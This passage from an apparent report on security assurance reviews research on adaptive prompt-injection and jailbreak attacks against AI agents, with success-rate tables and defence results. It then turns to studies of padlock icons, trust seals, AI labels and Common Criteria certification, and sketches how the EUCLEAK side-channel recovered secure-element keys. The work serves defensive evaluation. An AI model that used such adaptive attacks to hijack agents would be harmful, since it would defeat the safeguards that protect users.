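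They also held a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part and beat every challenge. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants, taken together, succeeded 100% of the time. That comparison favors the contestants because it pools the efforts of hundreds of people, though real attackers can pool their efforts too.

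Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a cleaner comparison in *BrowseSafe++* because they used the same 1,024 tasks for both kinds of attack on seven models. They first tried hostile instructions, mostly from real websites, without changing them. When an attack failed, their software revised it and tried again, up to 64 attempts in all.

| Model | Success of unchanged attacks | Success after adaptation | Success after adaptation, where the attack had to change something |
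|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 93% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 94% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95% | 90% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% | 91% |

The last column covers attacks that had to change something beyond the agent's answer, such as a file. These attacks succeeded less often against every model.

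GPT-5.5 had the best score against unchanged attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than twice as often as against Claude Sonnet 5. A buyer who chose between the two using only the scores against unchanged attacks would have picked the model more vulnerable to adaptive ones.

The models also tended to fail on the same tasks. If their failures had been independent, attackers would have beaten all seven on about 12% of the tasks. They actually did so on 28%, which suggests that the models share weaknesses, as layers of protection can.

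He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They tested seven defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On average, the most successful static attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

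The two averages come from different cases, however. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases. Adaptive attacks take far more resources to run, so they used only 40 cases, which they chose because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them. That choice probably explains some of the increase. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the worst-case rate rose from 6% to 50% for a detector called PIGuard but only from 46% to 58% for the undefended model.

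Whether a system passes also depends on how capable the attacker is. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had AI models attack one another in 100 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted three weaker models in every scenario, though each had 150 attempts per scenario. By the rule of three, resisting in all 100 scenarios suggests a failure rate of at most 3%. But when Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320. Each of the other six models in the experiment resisted in at most ten scenarios when attackers had 320 attempts.

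The results from Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind show how much a perfect score can depend on the choice of attacker. They don't predict losses in real products, because the team switched off the protections that normally surround the Gemini models and its attackers aimed at arbitrary actions, many of them harmless.

### Defences that held up better

Some newer defences have done well against adaptive attacks. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) train a model so that its internal activity just before it answers is the same for a disguised request as for a plain one. Adaptive jailbreaks succeeded against the five undefended models almost every time. After the training, the jailbreaks almost never succeeded against three of the five.

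The method was less reliable against prompt injection, and on one model, Gemma-4-E4B, it did not hold up against adaptive attacks. Shah and colleagues also compared it with a method that trains on the model's answers instead of its internal activity. Here, too, a static test would have favoured the method that was weaker against adaptive attacks. On the model GPT-OSS-20B, training on answers worked better against static prompt injections, but adaptive injections succeeded against it 57% of the time, compared with 37% for training on internal activity.

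He and colleagues developed their own defence, which trains an agent to check that each action it plans follows from the user's task. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the average success rates on the two models were 2.9% and 3.8%. The Qwen agent completed 61% of ordinary tasks with the defence and 62% without it. This matters because an agent that refused every request would pass any red-team test but be useless. Two of the six attacks never succeeded against the Qwen model, but with only 40 cases, the true success rate for each could still be about 7%.

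Defences can learn too. The system in *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) writes a new security rule after each successful attack that it detects. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, it cut the success rate of one adaptive jailbreak method from 50% to 7.8% and of another from 98% to 17.8%. Llama Guard 3, a fixed filter, cut them only to 39.9% and 97.9%. The attackers had a limited number of queries, so these rates might be higher if they had more. The defence also started each test with no rules, so the results cover its performance both before and after learning.

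These three groups tested their own defences, as did the developers of the 12 earlier defences. Their results are more convincing because the groups used adaptive attacks, but an independent team might still find something they missed.

Many engineers hope for more from checks outside the model, such as monitoring code that permits or blocks an agent's actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to test these checks against attackers who know the rules. According to the paper, nobody yet knew whether the checks would withstand a strong adaptive attack.

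Adaptive tests can be weak too. *RAISED* (2026) describes a defence against prompt injection that an automated attacker could not beat in most of the set-ups tried. But the attacker had received no signal that would help it improve, and the paper concludes that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". It claims only that the defence resists static attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026), which presents an automated adaptive test, also warns that a low score on it does not guarantee a robust defence. Its attacks succeeded less often than static ones against some defences.

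One remedy is to try the same attack on a model that testers already know is vulnerable. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defended model is very weak evidence that the defense works. Kaur reports that AI laboratories routinely build models that could be used this way but almost never publish how often their tests find the vulnerabilities.

### Whether laboratory attackers are too strong

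Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether anyone can break a defence, not how hard it is. A company might object that few real attackers have the resources of a research laboratory. The researchers accept that detectors are still useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

The results from Chen and colleagues support this objection. Most of their attacks came from real websites, and without changes, the attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time. A model that resists static attacks may therefore be well protected against many of the attacks it encounters on the web today.

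That figure could understate the danger, though. Chen and colleagues took their real-world examples from pages that a classifier or a list of warning patterns had flagged, so they would have missed attacks subtle enough to escape both. Unskilled attackers can also copy published methods. And adaptive attacks no longer require a team of experts. In the experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, the attackers were general-purpose AI models, and the most capable model was by far the most successful.

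The right standard depends on what an attacker could gain. Few people would spend days of computing time to get one £900 refund, but some might do so to break into a bank's payment system. A test report is therefore more useful if it records how much effort an attack took. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares this effort for two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as the other. The institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail result would have hidden this difference.

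### Assurance or a search for faults

Researchers disagree about whether red-teaming can only find faults or can also provide assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system has some property. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) takes the view that it can provide assurance. It describes a field moving from clever individual attacks to disciplined engineering throughout a system's life, and predicts that automated red-teaming will become a central part of AI safety.

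*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) explains how test results could serve as evidence in a safety case for groups of AI agents that operate under shared rules. The developer sets the highest failure rates it will accept, tests the agents in their own setting, and approves only rules that keep failures below those rates. Any change to the model, its instructions, its resources or the rules requires a new test. The paper doesn't claim that its own test results apply to other systems, so other developers can reuse the procedure but have to run it themselves.

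Nasr and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that a test "cannot prove that a defense is robust", only fail to break it, so testers should try as hard as they can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that risks may still be high when a red team finds none. Results can change with the people on the team, their instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available to the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes red-teaming as an effective way to find vulnerabilities and a recognised part of risk assessment, but adds that red teams sometimes miss them.

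Part of the disagreement is about terminology. *Comparison requires valid measurement* notes that automated methods have blurred the line between red-teaming and benchmarking. A benchmark with a well-defined sample can estimate a failure rate, and the rule of three applies if it finds no failures. A search for the worst case produces either a successful attack or a record of failed attempts. That record can still support a claim, as long as the claim is no broader than the search.

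For instance, the retailer might report that three separate teams, each with a week and full knowledge of the defences, failed to get a refund from the June version by chat or email. A client could weigh that statement against its own risks, but could do very little with the phrase "independently red-teamed".

### What government testers say about their own tests

Raconteur's *What the UK's AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders* advises buyers not to treat a government test as official approval, because the institute has a narrow remit and the company that deploys an AI service remains responsible for how it behaves. In an early account of its methods, the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, explained that it would focus its pre-release tests on the areas where it could add the most value.

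In July 2026, the institute also warned that tests run on small computing budgets may understate the cyber risks of new models. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), it advised interpreting any estimate of those risks in light of the computing budget behind it. The warning concerns tests of what a model can do, not tests of its defences, but a clean result in either kind of test applies only to the budget used. A model that fails to break into a practice network on a small budget might succeed with more computing time.

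## How people read security labels: surveys and experiments

The conditions testers attach to a result help only if readers understand them. Researchers have studied this most closely for an older and simpler guarantee, the padlock that web browsers showed beside a site's address. Most of the people they asked overestimated what the padlock guaranteed.

### What people thought the padlock meant

Browsers showed a padlock when they connected to a site over HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The padlock meant that nobody between the browser and the site could read or alter the data they exchanged. It covered only the connection, so a thief who copied a bank's website could encrypt the connection to the copy, and visitors would see the same padlock as on the real site.

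In 2022, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, three researchers at Google, published *It builds trust with the customers*, a survey of 1,880 American Chrome users. Each respondent saw a picture of an unfamiliar online plant shop. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to see the padlock, a neutral "tune" icon that looks like two sliders, or no icon beside the address. Respondents rated the shop's security and trustworthiness, said whether they would probably continue with an order, and explained their ratings in their own words.

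At the end, all participants saw the padlock and picked its meanings from a list. Seventy percent picked the correct answer, that the connection to the website is secure. But 74% picked "the website is secure", and 51% thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data. Only 11% expected a secure connection and nothing else. Another 59% expected a secure connection along with other protections, and the remaining 30% expected only other protections, such as a defence against phishing. The researchers report that the last two groups, 89% of participants, had misconceptions.

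That count is strict, because someone who ticked both "the website is secure" and "the connection to the website is secure" may have thought they meant the same thing, and people tend to tick several answers when a list offers several plausible ones. The belief that entering data is safe is harder to excuse, because a phishing site can steal a password sent over an encrypted connection.

Carroll's *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?* reports a similar result from a separate survey, in which a team at Cardiff Metropolitan University questioned 528 web users, more than half of whom had a degree. Of the 463 who answered the padlock question, 63% said they knew or thought they knew what it meant, but only 7% gave the right meaning, so at least roughly eight in nine of the confident respondents were wrong. Some thought the padlock meant that the site was genuine, others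 that it contained no viruses or suspicious links.

### How much weight the padlock carried

Many people did not look at the security icon, so misunderstanding it could do them little harm. When von Zezschwitz and colleagues asked respondents how they had judged the shop, 44% of those who saw the padlock mentioned it. Among the other respondents, 23% noticed that the tune icon had replaced it and 26% noticed that it was missing altogether. Most people instead mentioned the shop's appearance or content.

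Respondents who noticed the padlock gave it a lot of weight. The table shows the share of respondents who said they would probably continue with the order.

| Icon beside the address | All respondents | People who mentioned the padlock or its absence | The same people after reading Chrome's page information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 89% | 94% |
| Tune icon | 53% | 21% | 78% |
| No icon | 50% | 17% | 78% |

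Because the researchers assigned the icons at random, the drop from 74% to 50% is good evidence that the padlock itself affected people's answers. Misreading the padlock may also have raised trust. Among people who mentioned it, 88% of those with misconceptions found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood the icon, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Some of the hesitation without a padlock was reasonable, since the connection could have been unencrypted.

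The last column of the table concerns a panel that opens when a user clicks the icon. The panel showed that the connection was secure and gave details of the site's certificate and cookies, but it contained nothing about whether the shop would deliver any plants. Yet among people who had noticed that the padlock was missing, the share willing to order rose to 78%. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues conclude that browsers can explain connection security better in a panel than with an icon. But the panel may have removed a fair worry about encryption or persuaded people that the shop was honest, and the survey can't distinguish between these effects.

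### Phishing sites with padlocks

The misreading was dangerous because criminals could get the padlock too. In slides about the survey, von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite an estimate by the security firm PhishLabs that 82.7% of phishing attacks in early 2021 used the certificates that HTTPS requires. They also cite the FBI's 2019 advice not to trust a site just because it has a lock icon. *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, 2023) reports that nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS by then, as did more than 95% of page loads in Chrome on Windows.

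A rough calculation shows how little the padlock could tell anyone about a site's honesty. Imagine 1,000 links in unexpected emails, of which 100 lead to phishing sites. If 83% of the phishing sites and 95% of the honest ones use HTTPS, 83 phishing sites and 855 honest ones show a padlock. The chance that a site with a padlock is a phishing site is

83 / (83 + 855) ≈ 9%,

compared with 10% before anyone looked at the icon. A missing padlock would be more informative. It would raise the chance to about 27%, because 17 phishing sites and 45 honest ones would lack it.

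Experiments on what people do, rather than what they say, have had mixed results. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues describe direct evidence of harm from a 2019 study by Ma and others, in which more participants clicked phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when the browser showed signs of HTTPS. But in a 2007 study by Schechter and others, when the padlock was missing from a simulated bank's site, everyone who reached the password page still entered the password. One explanation is that people notice a reassuring sign more readily than its absence. Only about a quarter of the respondents in Google's survey noticed that the padlock was missing, even though the researchers had asked them to think about security.

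### Why Chrome replaced the icon

Google redesigned the padlock in 2016 after finding that many users misunderstood it, but the misunderstanding persisted. In May 2023, the Chrome team announced that a tune icon would replace the padlock on desktop computers from September, in version 117, with the same change on Android. The team chose the tune icon because it does not imply trustworthiness, looks more clickable and is already associated with settings. The padlock stayed inside the panel that the icon opens, next to the statement about the connection. Chrome also continued to mark unencrypted sites as insecure, which makes sense because users could learn much more from a missing padlock than from a present one.

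The change was partly a result of the spread of HTTPS. In 2013, only 14% of the million most popular sites supported it, so the padlock drew attention to a protection that most sites lacked. Ten years later, encryption was normal, and people on shared networks were much safer from eavesdroppers. Encryption was still as valuable as before, but the padlock no longer distinguished one site from another.

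The Chrome team tested the replacement before adopting it. The Chromium Blog reports that users in the trial opened the site controls more often and expressed no confusion. The post gives no figures and does not report whether they became less likely to trust phishing sites. No one seems to have published a field measurement of that effect since, so the case for the change rests on the surveys and the team's reasoning.

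The trial also contradicted a result of the survey. When von Zezschwitz and colleagues asked people where they would click to learn about the shop's security, 50% clicked the padlock and 40% the tune icon. In the trial, real users opened the controls more often with the tune icon. They may have wanted to change a setting rather than check a shop, but the difference is a good reason not to use survey clicks to predict behaviour.

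### Privacy seals

Some websites display a seal from an organisation that has checked their privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined what would happen to a reader who took such a seal as a sign of general good conduct. Edelman checked about half a million popular sites against ratings from the firm SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software signed up to sites with new email addresses and installed their downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware.

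By SiteAdvisor's measure, 5.4% of the sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were untrustworthy, more than twice the 2.5% rate among sites without one.

Much of this was due to the certification's limited scope. TRUSTe required a site to disclose how it collected and used personal information, but did not restrict how many emails the site sent or what its software did. One certified site offered "free" gifts under a privacy policy that let it share users' addresses. Testers gave the site an address, which received 485 emails in a week.

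Edelman's other explanation is adverse selection, in which the sites with the most to hide have the strongest reason to seek a seal. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and earned fees from the sites it certified. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a reader who knew these figures should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

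Stricter checking may have helped. BBBOnLine, a rival certifier, examined applicants in more detail, and 284 of the 287 sites it had certified in the sample were trustworthy. That is a higher share than for sites on average, but with so few sites the difference could be due to chance.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Those figures suggest that TRUSTe's review was substantive, but they don't show how certified sites compared with uncertified ones. A fairer objection is that the study judged sites by SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and a site could fail those tests while keeping every promise that TRUSTe had certified. But the seal on such a site would still mislead a reader who assumed that it covered spam and spyware.

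Some people don't know which trust marks exist. In *Britain's £5 Billion Trust Problem*, a survey of 1,560 British adults by the certification company Amtivo, 31.9% thought they recognised at least one of three trust marks that the company had invented. The survey is only minor evidence because Amtivo benefits from worry about fakes.

### Labels for AI systems

Experiments with AI labels usually test whether a label raises trust, and few test whether readers know what the label covers.

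*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with a traffic-light label that rated only data security and privacy. Pfeuffer showed 102 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants carrying the label. Better ratings raised people's trust in the product, lowered their anxiety about it and increased what they would pay. In the 2026 study, Pfeuffer told 100 people that the same label rated AI trustworthiness in general, and trust again rose with the rating.

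The earlier result shows that information about one property can change how people judge a whole product. It does not prove that anyone made a mistake, because good privacy is a fair reason to trust a voice assistant somewhat more. Both studies also found that people rated products without a label about the same as products with a middling one. People seem to have assumed moderate quality when they had no information.

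*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 participants, on a label for "trustworthy AI". The label was applied to fictional systems, including MyJob, which screened job applications. It raised people's intention to use the systems, their trust in the systems' competence, and their trust in the systems' goodwill and integrity, which was measured with statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being". In the largest experiment, the label raised goodwill and integrity ratings for a music recommender by about one point on a seven-point scale, and the effect was similar for MyJob.

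That effect would probably be smaller in a shop. In the largest experiment, de Almeida and colleagues told the comparison group that the system had not received a certification label, but sellers rarely point out that a product lacks one.

Adding detail to the label raised trust further. Listing seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised competence ratings by about half a point more than the label without the list, even though the list gave no test results. Anyone who adds text to a label to prevent scope errors should therefore test whether it narrows what people think the label covers or merely impresses them.

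The wording of a label may matter less than its presence. Dorsch and Deroy (2024) found in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* that the choice between those two words made no significant difference to people's attitudes to AI in cars, with one exception. People were more likely to think that a "trustworthy" system cared about human wellbeing, which no engineering test of a car's software could establish.

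Other studies found weaker effects. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people and found that labels raised trust and willingness to use AI. Their interviews, however, suggested that labels eased worries about privacy more readily than worries about performance. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally did not affect trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but understood these seals least. A retailer that advertises an "independently red-teamed" assistant is making much the same kind of claim, which customers may want without understanding it well.

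### Stated trust and behaviour

Most of these results come from asking people about hypothetical products. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) criticise the common practice of measuring trust with general ratings unrelated to how well a system performs. Researchers can use such ratings to tell that a label raised trust, but not whether people ended up trusting the system too much.

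In an experiment reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (June 2026), 2,610 people used a sycophantic AI system, meaning one that flatters users and agrees with them too readily. Some saw no label, some saw a notice that the system was an AI, and others saw a warning about sycophancy, with or without a description of its effects. The sycophancy warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the system and their stated likelihood of returning to it, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them.

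Even the changes in trust were small, between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The experiment tested warnings rather than guarantees, but it gives little reason to expect a line of small print to stop people from relying on a system too much.

A security guarantee may also affect what people do without affecting how much trust they report. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) looks at mathematical proofs that programs that invest people's money meet their specifications. Its subtitle raises the possibility that such a proof is irrelevant to the trust users report "yet decisive for investment behavior". If so, a survey could miss an effect on how people invest.

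Experience with a system may also correct a first impression. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarizes an online experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Certification raised initial trust from 3.19 to 3.53 and made people slightly less vigilant, but after they had used the system, its reliability mattered far more than the certificate. The extra trust wasn't always misplaced, because certification also helped people follow correct advice from an unreliable system more often.

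That kind of correction depends on seeing mistakes. Someone who checks an AI system's answers against known results will soon learn how often it is wrong, but the retailer's manager may not see a prompt injection until one succeeds.

### Expert readers

Nearly all participants in these studies were members of the public, and some samples were narrower. De Almeida and colleagues recruited participants for their first two experiments through social media and direct messages, and most lived in Germany and had degrees. A regulator reading a system card, or an engineer reading a certificate written for expert buyers, has more training and time than these participants had, and a much longer document to read.

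Training might prevent the simplest mistakes, such as mistaking encryption for a sign of honesty, but it might also lead to different ones. An engineer who understands a sandbox perfectly may know little about the refund service it connects to, and a regulator with forty system cards to read may rely on the summaries.

Some people interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) worried that the measurements on a detailed AI label would overwhelm or bore ordinary users, and one thought that most people probably don't care about understanding the system properly. These are opinions about how other people would read a label, not observations of anyone reading one.

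There appears to be no published experiment on how expert readers interpret AI system cards, though one would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give purchasing officers and security engineers the retailer's full test report, its one-paragraph summary or only the phrase "independently red-teamed", and then ask whether the test had covered hostile emails. They could also ask each participant to set a limit on the refunds that the assistant may pay without a clerk's approval, to measure how much money participants would risk based on what they had read.

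## The record of certified security products

Buyers relied on security certificates long before anyone sold AI assistants. Governments often buy firewalls, operating systems and smart cards only if an independent laboratory has examined them, and large companies that handle payment cards must pass a yearly inspection. These schemes have run for decades, so researchers can compare what certifiers approved with what later went wrong.

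### How a product gets its certificate

The Common Criteria is the main international standard for evaluating security products. More than thirty countries recognise its certificates, and an evaluation can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In *SoK*, Patel (2026) describes these evaluations from experience at an accredited American laboratory.

The vendor first chooses which part of the product the laboratory will examine, called the target of evaluation. Everything else is the operational environment, which the evaluators assume behaves properly. A vendor can leave out features that most customers use, or assign a security function to the environment. If the vendor specifies that a company directory handles logins, the laboratory doesn't test them. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed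 that no attacker could connect a malicious device to the local network.

The vendor lists the security claims it wants checked, often taking them from a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product. The laboratory examines only those claims. Its staff follow the vendor's instructions to set up one version of the product in one particular way, known as the evaluated configuration, and then test it. If a customer changes an important setting or installs the next version, the certificate no longer covers the product.

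Finally, a national agency reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The certificate traditionally includes an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7, which indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. The level is easy to mistake for a security score. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro imagines a customer who needs software that always paints the screen black. A program that very reliably paints the screen red could receive level 4 but be useless to this customer. The United States has since dropped the levels and now checks every product in a category against the same profile.

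A careful buyer can find all four parts of the guarantee's scope in the published documents. Patel reports that buyers rarely open them.

### Windows and its well-behaved users

In October 2002, Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had received a Common Criteria certificate at level 4. Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, read the protection profile behind it. The profile was meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection against accidental or casual attempts to get around security. It excluded determined, hostile, well-funded attackers and did not fully address malicious software developers or administrators.

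Shapiro took this to mean that users should not connect the computer to the internet or run email, and should install software only from developers they trusted completely. As TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) points out, the profile also applied to a networked computer only if the whole network operated under the same constraints and the same management. An office that used Windows 2000 to read email from strangers was therefore far outside the guarantee, even if it had bought the certified version.

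Shapiro's essay on the Windows EAL4 evaluation is a polemic, and it is unfair to the evaluators in places. Shapiro claims that a level 4 evaluation need not examine the software at all, but evaluators at that level do test the product. Shapiro also concedes that no more complete profile for operating systems existed at the time and that commercial Unix-based systems were no better in this respect. In *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jarvis (2004) complained that critics cited the essay whenever the Common Criteria came up, but agreed that people often overstate what an assurance level means.

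Microsoft's own staff read the levels both ways. When two later versions of Windows reached level 4, the company's post *Windows Server 2003 and XP SP2 have achieved Common Criteria EAL4* called the result "a measure of how secure" they were. Another Microsoft post, *The importance of Evaluated Configuration*, warned buyers not to treat Windows and its rival SuSE Linux as equals just because both had level 4+, since the Windows evaluation had covered more uses. The second post was right about scope, and its argument also applies to the first post's claim.

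### What later went wrong with certified products

Janovsky and colleagues compared the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates with the US government's National Vulnerability Database. They found at least one known vulnerability for 88 (5.4%) of the active certificates and 274 (7.4%) of the archived ones.

Both shares are probably too low. The researchers' software could match only 684 certificates, 13% of the total, to the product names the database uses, and not every flaw gets into the database. Just over half of the matched certificates had a known vulnerability, but that share is probably too high for all products, because a product often gets a database entry when someone reports a flaw in it. The researchers also counted flaws in parts of a product that the vendor had left outside the evaluation, arguing that most users would expect the certificate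 to cover those parts.

About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public only after certification. The other 41% were already public, though vendors may have fixed some of them in the certified version.

Janovsky and colleagues calculated rank correlations to test whether products that underwent tougher evaluations were more secure. These correlations range from −1 to +1, and a negative value means that products with higher evaluation levels tended to have fewer or milder vulnerabilities.

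| What the level measures | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Configuration management, capabilities | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Configuration management, scope | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
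| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |

A product's overall assurance level had almost no relationship with its number of vulnerabilities, but higher levels were associated with less severe ones. The same was true of the more specific requirements. Configuration management, which means tracking exactly which parts and versions make up the product, was as strongly associated with lower severity as vulnerability assessment was.

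These correlations are evidence that the levels carry some information, though they don't prove that stricter evaluation prevents severe flaws. Careful vendors may choose higher levels, or vendors may seek them mainly for simple products that are easier to secure. The study also has no comparison group of uncertified products, so it can't show how much difference certification makes. It leaves smart cards out of these calculations because that industry seldom reports flaws to the database.

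Vendors can fix a certified product through a maintenance update without repeating the whole evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates to products in which someone had found a vulnerability since certification. One update fixed three vulnerabilities that were already public when the product was certified three years earlier. Another included an instruction to keep a vulnerable feature switched off. Several included the claim that a vulnerability lay outside the target of evaluation, with the reasons given in a report that the public can't read.

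### Nine ways an evaluation can fail

Patel's paper classifies what goes wrong during and after an evaluation. Four of its nine types of failure mostly cause the vendor delay and expense. The product may lack something the protection profile requires. It may behave differently from the vendor's document; for example, the document may list twelve encryption options when the evaluator finds nine. The records may be too poor to support the verdict, or the vendor may be unable to document cryptography bought from a supplier.

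The other five can mislead a buyer even when the certificate is valid. One is a badly drawn boundary. Another is uneven testing. Evaluators can easily test how a device answers incoming connections. They may struggle to make it start its own, so they test outgoing connections less thoroughly, but the certificate shows the same pass for both.

Buyers also overestimate what a laboratory's vulnerability analysis involves. They may picture skilled attackers spending weeks on the product. In the American type of evaluation, laboratory staff search public sources for known flaws and test whatever ideas the search suggests, assuming an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. Patel mentions a certified card PIN terminal that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line.

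The remaining two failures happen after the sale. Customers may never run the product in its evaluated configuration, because the instructions are in a supplement that few administrators read, and some settings may be lost when the product restarts. Customers who do run it that way will eventually have to choose between installing a security patch, which takes them off the certified version, and keeping a known vulnerability.

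Patel argues that an evaluation produces a great deal of knowledge, which the certificate reduces to one bit, "certified". One proposed remedy is a command that would make a device report whether it is in its evaluated configuration. This would reveal when settings have drifted, but it would not fix a shallow vulnerability analysis.

The classification draws on public records and on one person's work at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and Patel makes no claim about how common each failure is. Seven of the nine failures come from decisions that a product team could make differently. Even a well-intentioned team could not avoid the other two, because a vulnerability analysis always has limits and a certificate always describes a fixed version. Both problems are worse for AI, because a machine-learning component has no list of permitted behaviours for a laboratory to check one by one,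 and its version changes whenever its developer retrains it.

Janovsky and colleagues point out that vendors pay the laboratories, which gives the laboratories a reason to pass products that should fail. The privacy certifier TRUSTe had the same conflict of interest because it earned fees from the sites it approved.

### EUCLEAK

The Windows 2000 guarantee could be accurate even though its readers expected too much of it, but in other cases the guarantee itself was wrong. The clearest example is a flaw in chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. About 80 Common Criteria evaluations missed it over 14 years before *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) reported it.

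The chips are secure elements, small processors that should keep a secret key safe even if a thief has the chip. They are in passports, computers and the YubiKey 5, a small device people plug in to prove their identity when they log in to a website. The website sends the device a challenge, and the device signs it with a secret key.

Each signature also requires a fresh random number, k, which must stay secret. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The chip computes the second of them as

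s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N,

where d is the secret key, h is a digest of the message and N is a public constant. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the equation to get the key:

d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N.

To find k⁻¹, the chip ran a version of Euclid's algorithm, and the time each step took depended on the numbers involved. Infineon had tried to hide k by multiplying it by a random mask, but the mask was too short. Roche, of the French security firm NinjaLab, used a probe near the chip to record its electromagnetic emissions. He could work out the masked number from the timing of the steps and use it to recover the key.

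An attacker would need to get hold of the victim's device for a few minutes, open its plastic case and take the measurements. To escape notice, the attacker would also have to repair the case and return the device. The calculations took Roche about a day, though better software could cut this to less than an hour. The attacker could then log in with a copy of the key, but would also have to steal the password if the website requires one. The attacker would have to repeat the measurements for every other account.

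The basic equipment cost about €10,000. For the YubiKey, Roche used an oscilloscope that added another €30,000, but thinks the cheaper one would have been enough. Developing the attack took two years, with long breaks.

The attack was still within the scope of the certificates' guarantee. Most of the evaluations used the highest level of vulnerability assessment, and the rest used the second highest. Both levels are meant to cover skilled attackers with physical access.

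The laboratories repeatedly examined the same cryptographic library, in successive versions and on different chips, so the 80 passed evaluations were not independent trials. Roche also knew of no earlier attack of this kind on this version of Euclid's algorithm, and other researchers had described the algorithm as safe. If every laboratory believed it was safe, further evaluations would have added little evidence, just as a fourth layer of protection adds little when it shares a weakness with the other three.

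Roche told the companies and certification agencies about the flaw in April 2024 and published his findings in September. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and shipped the new version in May, but owners of older keys can't update them. Infineon had a working patch by July. The German agency BSI later certified three updated Infineon chips and found that Germany's identity card was not vulnerable, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

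Roche advised people to keep using their YubiKeys. The keys' main purpose is to stop phishing, which attackers usually carry out remotely, without touching the device. Someone who gave up a YubiKey for a password alone would make the reverse scope error, treating a failure against one threat as a failure against all of them.

### ROCA

ROCA, an earlier flaw in Infineon's library that researchers disclosed in 2017, was more dangerous because an attacker could work out some secret keys from the matching public keys, without physical access to the chip. It affected chips with high-level certificates, including those in Estonia's national identity cards.

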